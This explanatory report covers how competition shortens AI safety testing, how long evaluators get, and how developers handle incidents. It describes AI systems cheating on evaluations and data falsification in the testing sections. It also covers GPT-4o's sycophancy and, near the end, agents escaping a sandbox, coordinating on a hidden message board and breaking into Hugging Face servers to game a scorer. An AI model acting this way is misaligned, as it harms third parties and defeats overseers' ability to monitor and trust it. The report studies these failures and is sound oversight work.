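Competition can shorten testing even when every developer would prefer more of it. In a hypothetical example, developer A has a model ready today, and developer B will have a similar one in three weeks. Each can release its model as soon as it is ready or test it for four more weeks. Customers move to whichever model is out first, so each day of lead earns the company ahead $1 million and costs the other the same amount. Four weeks of testing saves a developer $10 million in lawsuits, repairs and lost reputation.

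The table shows who leads, and what each company gains or loses in millions of dollars.

| | B releases when ready | B tests for four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A releases when ready | A leads by 21 days; A +21, B −21 | A leads by 49 days; A +49, B −39 |
| A tests for four weeks | B leads by 7 days; A +3, B +7 | A leads by 21 days; A +31, B −11 |

Extra testing would save A $10 million but shorten its lead by 28 days, so A is $18 million better off skipping it, whatever B does. B has the same incentive, so neither tests. If both had tested, A would have kept its 21-day lead and each company would have been $10 million better off. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma disappears if a day of lead is worth less than about $360,000, or if failures cost the developer more. The table leaves out harm to people who can't make the developer pay for it, which makes testing more valuable to society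 than to either company.

Developers compete with each other again every few months, which could help them cooperate on testing. Each could agree to test for as long as its rival does, and drop the agreement if the rival cheats. But each would need to know how long the other had tested, which is hard to tell from outside. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for coordinated pacing, and the signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone.

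### GPT-5.2 after Gemini 3

The best-documented case of a rival affecting a release date is from late 2025. About two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and delayed several projects to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. In a memo, he promised that a new reasoning model, which beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, would come out the following week, according to Fortune (2025). 9to5Mac, citing The Verge, reported that OpenAI was aiming for 9 December. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* added that the company had originally planned the release for later that month. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December.

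Simo told reporters that the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn inferred that OpenAI had finished the model before the code red, because some customers had already been testing it for several weeks. Some employees had reportedly wanted to postpone the release and keep working on the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*.

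These accounts are compatible. OpenAI couldn't have built GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, but it could have released a nearly finished model early. If the original date was also in December, the release moved up by less than three weeks. That is short compared with months of development, but it may be a large part of the time left for final tests and corrections. The hurry may also have been unnecessary, since Altman told CNBC on release day that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared.

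### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Competition also shows up in the developers' safety policies. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 deals with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with "High" capability significantly increases existing risks of such harm, and one with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. But if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may adjust the safeguards that it requires of itself in that area. It set three conditions:

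- OpenAI judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

The reasoning is that once people can get a dangerous capability elsewhere, OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm. The third condition limits a race to the bottom. If two developers both had this clause, the stricter one could relax almost to the other's level, but the laxer one couldn't then use the clause to go lower. But the laxer developer would still set the level for both, and OpenAI itself judges whether the first condition holds. The clause concerns safeguards rather than release dates, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI released any model early.

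Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped a commitment to pause. The original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures can't keep up. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, those others would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

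One executive, whom Semafor quoted from an interview with TIME, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons: tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. As an example of the last, it cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

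Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. The second promise resembles the agreement that would get developers A and B to test, and it has the same weakness. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant rival, so Anthropic has not promised to wait in a close race where even one competitor is careless or secretive.

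*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, found that the company hadn't lowered any existing safeguard, although GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative". By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 and still included an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The policy change can't explain why Anthropic sped up in 2025, but it removes a constraint that might have slowed later releases.

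### Customers, investors and governments

The value of a day's lead depends on how easily customers switch. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported that AI models had a half-life of six weeks, based on data from Vercel, a cloud platform for software developers. Most AI traffic on Vercel went to models less than two months old. Vercel's users can probably switch more easily than a hospital or bank that has to approve each new model. When customers switch quickly, a developer that releases late loses income at once, but it can win the same customers back when its model arrives.

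Frequent releases are partly advertising. In IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, Ahmed Abbasi of the University of Notre Dame said developers are competing for customers' budgets while reminding customers that they innovate at least as fast as their rivals. Zhen Lu, who runs the AI company Runpod, said companies have to keep drawing attention to themselves. Altman told CNBC that "we're all" iterating faster, but he attributed part of that week's rush of releases to people returning from summer holidays.

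Releases are also aimed at investors. At the time of the code red, OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, according to Fortune. The following spring, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, privately questioned whether it could pay for future computing contracts unless revenue grew faster, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026). By September, private investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* reported that Anthropic expected to list its shares within weeks, while OpenAI had put off its own listing until 2027.

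Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at Gartner, told Sullivan that AI companies time releases to keep market share, secure business customers or shape investors' expectations. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, thinks both companies have to show investors a repeatable process rather than a single success before they go public. He also asked whether faster releases bring lasting profits or merely shorten each model's life while costs stay high. If they mostly shorten it, developers have less time to earn back what they spent on each model.

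Chinese developers add pressure on price. Many of their models have open weights, so customers can run them without paying the developer for access. NDTV cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei of 16 models from ten leading Chinese companies in September 2026, compared with at least ten to twelve models and variants from the big American companies. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models. If they are right, competitors can use each release to catch up, and an American developer has to release again sooner to stay ahead.

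President Donald Trump has told AI leaders that they shouldn't slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins", and his main concern is China. This turns the problem of developers A and B into one between countries, where it is even harder to check what the other side is doing. There is also a domestic reason for speed, because roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios.

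The government has also slowed releases, for example by asking OpenAI to stagger the rollout of GPT-5.6. In August 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, thought politics had become a new bottleneck. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, he said that frontier releases were clearly slowing, and that Anthropic had finished training a model called Metis in February but had not formally released it. His other example was that OpenAI had not released its next generation, but GPT-6 Astra came out 15 days later. If he was right about Metis, a trained model went unreleased for at least six months, which shows that developers have a lot of freedom over release dates.

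### The case for speed

A slower release schedule would also have kept users on more expensive models for longer. According to Engadget, OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol and Luna up to 50% below the promotional prices of their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, down from $5 and $25 for Opus 5.

New models can also behave better. OpenAI reported that Sol makes about half as many factual mistakes as its predecessor, and that both new models lie less about the results of their coding work. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 tried to get around boundaries about 85% less often than past models. If those results hold in ordinary use, another four weeks of testing would have kept people on the worse model for that much longer, a drawback that the example of A and B leaves out.

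However, these results come from the companies' own tests. Opus 5.5 often showed signs of suspecting it was being tested, which Anthropic admitted makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Both companies also delivered the fixes together with other changes to their models. A developer that can apply a fix to the model people already use can help them quickly and still take longer over the next model.

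## Is there enough time to test a model before it is released?

Testers usually have enough time before a release to run thousands of tests, but often too little to build new ones, read the results closely and work out what they mean. Outside groups report having had between three days and about four weeks to test recent models. More computing power speeds up only some steps of an evaluation, and tests go out of date as models improve.

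### The steps of an evaluation

Before a pre-deployment evaluation can start, the developer has to choose a version of the model, agree confidentiality terms with the testers and give them a way to use it. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without the usual safety restrictions, and the raw chain of thought (the text a model writes while it reasons). The delays at this stage come from contracts, security and waiting for a nearly finished version, so more computing power doesn't shorten them.

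The testers then set up the tools the model needs to carry out long tasks. These are a harness, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, and usually a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes do no damage. A poor harness can make a strong model look weak. Engineers have to write and debug these tools, though they can do much of that before the model arrives.

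Computing power helps most with running the tests, because thousands of copies of a model can work at once. Each copy may also work quickly. The Korean news site Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on a task that could take a human security expert about 12 hours, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. But testers can't split up one long run, so if a model works on a task for three days, the test takes three days however many copies are running.

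A low score may mean that the model lacks a skill, or that it had poor instructions, ran out of its computing allowance or refused to answer. Testers therefore try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63% on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, below the expert benchmark of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to get a cautious upper limit, the score rose to 90%. More computing power helps with only part of this work. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI's standard cyber tests allow 2.5 million tokens, but that the institute has used up to 100 million in experiments and thinks larger budgets could raise scores. But finding a better prompt or tool takes a series of attempts, each of which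 depends on the one before.

People also have to check what the model did. In another of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. When OpenAI analysed the transcripts, it found that some interim versions had inferred the number from a label in the test software that included "single_true". Other AI models can read the transcripts first, and AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps evaluators decide which parts to study closely, but people still have to settle the unclear cases.

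Writing up the results takes more staff time. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR understood this as a check for confidential information, not an approval of its conclusions. Published results can still contain errors. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health test that it had configured wrongly.

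The last step is to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. In its account of that decision for Astra, OpenAI says the model built an attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which meant adding safeguards against both people misusing the model and the model acting without permission.

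Decisions are harder when a result falls close to a threshold. One threshold for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 was whether AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out a doubling. Anthropic's system card put the models below the threshold. A day after the release, the company disclosed in a filing for its share listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

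Suppose an evaluation takes 20 working days, six of them for running the tests. Even with unlimited computing power, it would take 14 days. A developer that wants results much sooner has to start earlier, employ more people or leave out part of the evaluation.

### From six months to a few days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to assess new models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, says GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, whereas testers had days for o3. OpenAI released o3 five days after the Financial Times report. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less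 than a week, and quotes one of them as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The year before, the Washington Post had reported that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week.

The Financial Times's sources also objected to which versions of its models OpenAI was testing. Some tests used earlier checkpoints rather than the released version, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI had also promised to check for misuse with specially trained versions of its models, for example to see how much a model could help with biological weapons after extra training on the subject. According to the newspaper, it had done this only with older, less capable models.

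OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. On customised models, OpenAI said that it followed best practice and that no standard required the extra training.

The six months and the few days are hard to compare because the first figure seems to cover all of GPT-4's testing, and the second only the time particular testers had. GPT-4 was also a large and unfamiliar advance, whereas o3 followed o1, so OpenAI already had tests for a reasoning model. That could justify a shorter evaluation, but hardly one of a few days for a model that led Epoch AI's index at release. OpenAI has since improved one part of its testing by checking for the most dangerous biological capabilities in a version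 of Astra that doesn't refuse requests, though this isn't the same as training a model further on biology.

### How long outside testers get

METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR had API access over ten business days, used five tasks, and called its evaluation preliminary (METR, 2026). METR examined only whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It didn't assess how well the model behaved.

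Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. For two of those days, it had high-throughput access and could read the chain of thought. That was enough to run one simulated research task more than 30,000 times. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm bad data would do, Astra falsified data in none of 20,000 runs.

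Astra's results look very good, but its chain of thought showed that it suspected an evaluation in about half of the samples across Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting. Three days was enough time to collect the data, but not to find out whether Astra was honest or had recognised the test. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short window, low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

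| Model | Release | Time reported | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | Testing as a whole, according to The Decoder |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's safety tests, according to the Washington Post |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | Individual testers, according to City AM |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks | From the start of METR's access to release |
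| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Three days | Apollo's testing period |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Ten business days | METR's API access |

None of the later figures in the table comes close to six months. The rows measure different things, though, so the table doesn't show a steady decline.

Ten business days may be enough to test one model, but the next one arrives soon afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model about every 18 days in 2026. A team that spent two weeks on each would have four days left to write up its findings, repair its software and build new tests before starting again. The seven developers in Segreto's count together released a model every eight days, so covering them all would take two such teams. An evaluator can skip models, but it must then decide in advance which ones matter.

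AISI was short of time with Astra too. It couldn't complete its agentic tests of how well monitors can follow what the model is doing, and it said the limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It did build a new test based on recent cases in which models had carried out supply-chain attacks, planting malicious code in software that other people use. In simulations where the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra did something of this kind in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. AISI didn't know how much Astra's suspicion that the environment was fake had influenced these results, and it was still running experiments on this when OpenAI released the model.

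AISI published its post on these attacks on 28 September, 25 days after the launch and six days after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The delay mattered less to OpenAI than to everyone else, because the company had the first findings before release and included them in the system card. AISI has published sooner after other launches, releasing its report on GPT-5.5 after a week and its results for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 after two days. The Astra test was new, however, so it needed more checking than an established test.

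Giving evaluators more access doesn't always give the public more information. METR assessed AI-driven research from inside Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Tests that models outgrow

METR's main measure, the time horizon, depends on having tasks long enough that the model fails them. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were that long. A different result on one of those five would change the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR therefore called measurements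 in this range unstable and stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol added a different problem in June. It cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it slipped exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. Its time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

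- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40.
- If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- If they count as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours.

A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but scoring the attempt as a failure could understate its ability, because it may have taken an easier route to a task it could do honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots.

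METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement seems reasonable, but it is less independent than a measurement would have been. AISI reported the same problem in July, having found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

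OpenAI is also having to replace its tests. For Astra, it retired the two tests it had used to identify High capability in cybersecurity, because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. On ExploitBench, one of the replacements, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but it may have remembered some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used another that it recalled from the same software. OpenAI therefore built a version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. That solves the problem for Astra, but a later model may well be trained on data from that summer, and OpenAI would then have to build another version.

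As models improve, tests have to get harder, and harder tests take longer to build. Testers ideally measure how long a task takes by having a skilled person do it. A 16-hour task takes that person two working days. A 160-hour task takes four weeks, which is as long as METR had with GPT-5 and twice as long as it had with Claude Opus 5.5. Testers can prepare such tasks before a model arrives, so the time needed limits how often they can renew a test suite, not how quickly they can use it. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update on publicly available models.

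### When the evidence needs a laboratory

Testers can't answer every question by running the model. Whether a chatbot helps an untrained person do dangerous biology depends on what that person manages to do in a laboratory, and having more chips doesn't make cells grow faster.

Researchers ran a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices in mid-2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Among participants with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the whole laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. In groups of roughly equal size, that is about four people compared with five. The trial gave no sign that AI helped people finish the workflow, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

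By the time the results came out, OpenAI's main line had gone from o3 through GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 Codex. The study found no clear benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, which is much weaker evidence about stronger models than a clear benefit would have been. If the mid-2025 models had clearly helped novices, stronger ones would probably help them too, unless better safeguards prevented it.

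Developers can deal with the delay by acting before the evidence is complete. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High capability in biology because it passed three of four computer-based tests, while acknowledging that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion. This approach is sensible, but it relies on the quick tests being good substitutes for the slow ones, and OpenAI suspected that two of the three tests Astra passed had become saturated.

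Anthropic used an exercise with human experts that fits more easily into a release schedule. According to the system card, quoted by thezvi, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The exercise is quick because it measures the quality of a plan, not whether anyone could carry it out, and relies on opinions about how long the work would otherwise take.

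### Automated testing

OpenAI's claim in 2025 that automation saves time now has more support. The company took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra produce the next turn in each. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses, and a monitor checked the transcripts for misbehaviour. No team of people could read that many transcripts in a few days. OpenAI counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

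The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real transcript out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of older models. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when tasks where either model showed such awareness were excluded, so awareness the models put into words doesn't explain the improvement.

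This method works well for checking whether a new model is better or worse than the last one at tasks people already give to models. It is weaker at finding new kinds of misbehaviour, because the past tasks reflect what people asked of earlier models, and they may ask a stronger model for different things. The monitor could also miss faults it was not built to detect. Automation can also save effort without hiding anything. AISI has published a tool called optstop, which stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the remaining computing power where uncertainty is high.

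### Testing during training

If the last weeks before a release are too short, testers can start earlier. In its report on GPT-5, METR said that developers would ideally do such evaluations before or during training. Testing during training also shows how a model changes. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control what appears in its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. This increase hadn't happened with previous models. A single test at the end would have shown that the ability was high, but not when it developed.

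Early testing also protects a company's staff, who use a model before the public does. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and then restricted its use for an initial period.

The drawback, which the Financial Times's sources raised, is that the checkpoint may differ from the finished model. OpenAI's answer that the two are nearly identical may not hold for every model. In May 2026, about a month after Claude Mythos Preview was announced, AISI tested a newer checkpoint with the same name. Shah reported that it solved a simulated cyberattack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. The earlier version can also be the stronger one. According to thezvi, METR's early version of Mythos 5.2 was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a stronger version is the safer error if the aim is to rule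 out a dangerous capability, but it can't confirm that the released model behaves well.

Testing the model alone, whether early or late, also leaves some questions unanswered. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which reassured METR that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model appears to misbehave much less, the training may have worked, or the model may have learned to avoid detection. METR said that telling these apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, and that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't provide that access.

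### Reusing earlier results

Developers can also save time by not repeating work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model doesn't advance the capability frontier set by the company's stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise compares it with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model overall that Anthropic had already assessed. Mythos 5.2 was more capable than its predecessors, so Anthropic reviewed its earlier arguments about alignment risk to see which ones the new model weakened.

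Reusing old test results is soundest for capabilities. If testers have shown that a stronger model can't do something dangerous, a weaker model with similar training probably can't either. But the tested model has to be stronger at the skill in question, because a model with a lower overall score may still be better at biology or hacking. The old tests must also have drawn out the stronger model's full ability, and the new model shouldn't come with more powerful tools or a much larger computing budget.

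Behaviour doesn't follow the same order. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 posed a very low alignment risk, but a higher one than previous Sonnet models. GPT-6 Astra is much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet in OpenAI's tests it respected security boundaries more often and was harder to monitor. Results from earlier models would not have shown these changes, so a developer needs to test behaviour and safeguards again for every model, even a cheap variant. It can reuse existing tests, as OpenAI did when it checked Astra against ways around its safeguards that people had found in earlier models.

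Small differences also add up. thezvi accepts that frequent releases more or less force Anthropic to base its arguments on what has changed between models, but fears that it will rely on an old argument for too long by dismissing each change as marginal. OpenAI's main-line models gained an average of only 2.4 points per release on Epoch AI's index between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, but over seven releases the gains came to about 17 points. A developer that compares each model only with the last could approve every release without ever examining the total change. It should measure the change from the last model it tested in full, and run full tests again once that change is large.

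## Are incidents understood before the next model is released?

Developers sometimes understand an incident before they release their next model, but seldom long before. OpenAI published its analysis of the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, the most severe incident it has identified, eight days before it began to release GPT-6 Astra. In three other cases from that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released at least two models before they told those affected, or the public, what had happened. In the two cases with detailed timelines, both at OpenAI, the company took longer to notice problems and act on warnings than to work out what caused the problems.

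### A fault that OpenAI withdrew within days

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the fault clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a full account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May, a week after the rollout ended.

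This fault was unusually easy to notice and undo. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. Any of them could recognise flattery. OpenAI also ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version, so it could remove the fault before it knew the cause.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, a score that steers a model during training towards some answers and away from others. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

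OpenAI's pre-launch tests had missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the developer compares their reactions with those of everyone else. The good A/B result isn't surprising, since people tend to like being flattered. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the test results over their impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

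OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations. The next model in its main line, GPT-5, came out 97 days after this account, which left plenty of time to put the new checks in place.

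### Five incidents and their lags

The table compares the GPT-4o fault with four incidents from 2026. The figures in brackets are days since the event began. "Disclosed" is when the developer first told either those affected or the public. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Incident | Event | Developer identified it | Disclosed | Detailed account | Releases between event and disclosure |
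|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | 27 April (2) | By 1 May (up to 6) | 2 May (7) | None |
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July (9) | 21 July (10) | 26 August (46) | None |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August (54) | 10 September (83) | By 3 October (up to 106) | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April 2026 | Unclear | 30 July (91–120) | By 2 September (125–154) | Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 |
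| Google's incident | May 2026 | Unclear | About 19 September (111–141) | Unclear | At least Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash |

A long lag can have different causes. The developer may not have noticed the event, or the people who noticed may not have told anyone who could act. The developer may have needed time to find the cause or build a remedy. It may also have known enough to say something but kept quiet.

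### Hugging Face: warnings before the attack

In July 2026, agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) left the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the breach.

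The nine days in the table, from the start of the attack until OpenAI knew it was responsible, leave out the earlier warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report, traces the behaviour back to a training run on 8 May. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating through an improvised message board and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI didn't open a security incident until 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail.

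The people leading that response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They closed the security hole they had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built another board. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began two days later.

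Some of OpenAI's staff had noticed the behaviour about six weeks before the attack, and the delay came from failing to pass on what they knew and act on it. The repair in early July also shows why it matters to explain a fault. Rolling back GPT-4o had worked without an explanation because the fault was in the version OpenAI withdrew. The July repair changed the software around the models, but the tendency to communicate without permission was in the models themselves and survived.

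Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in itself, and made it public on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Another internal alert followed on 19 July. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

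OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, and used them on many training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. An extra day would have helped only if someone had stopped the test, and nobody did so after the alert of 27 June.

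### Why the explanation took five weeks

OpenAI disclosed its role the day after discovering it, then took another 36 days to publish a full analysis. Hugging Face had published its post-mortem by 29 July, four weeks earlier. As the victim, Hugging Face could reconstruct the break-in from its own records, but explaining why the agents did it required access to their reasoning and training, which only OpenAI had.

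The extra time changed the explanation. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to obtain the solutions to the test. By late August, outside investigators had found that the agents could already produce the answers. They told Forlini that the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. A developer that acted on the first explanation might have hidden the solutions better without removing the motive for the attack. The attack gained the agents nothing, because the version of the scorer OpenAI used didn't run the check they were trying to pass.

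OpenAI's analysis identified two other likely causes. The first was that agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked on it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The second was training. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Some of the cheating had earned rewards, which may have taught the model to do more of it.

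*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a short outside investigation that included six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. The report covers 26 June to 13 July, and the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI provided are concentrated in the last week of that period. The report therefore leaves out the first signs in May and most of a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own network, which continued until 19 July. Fortune (2026) noted on 7 September that OpenAI had set the terms of the review.

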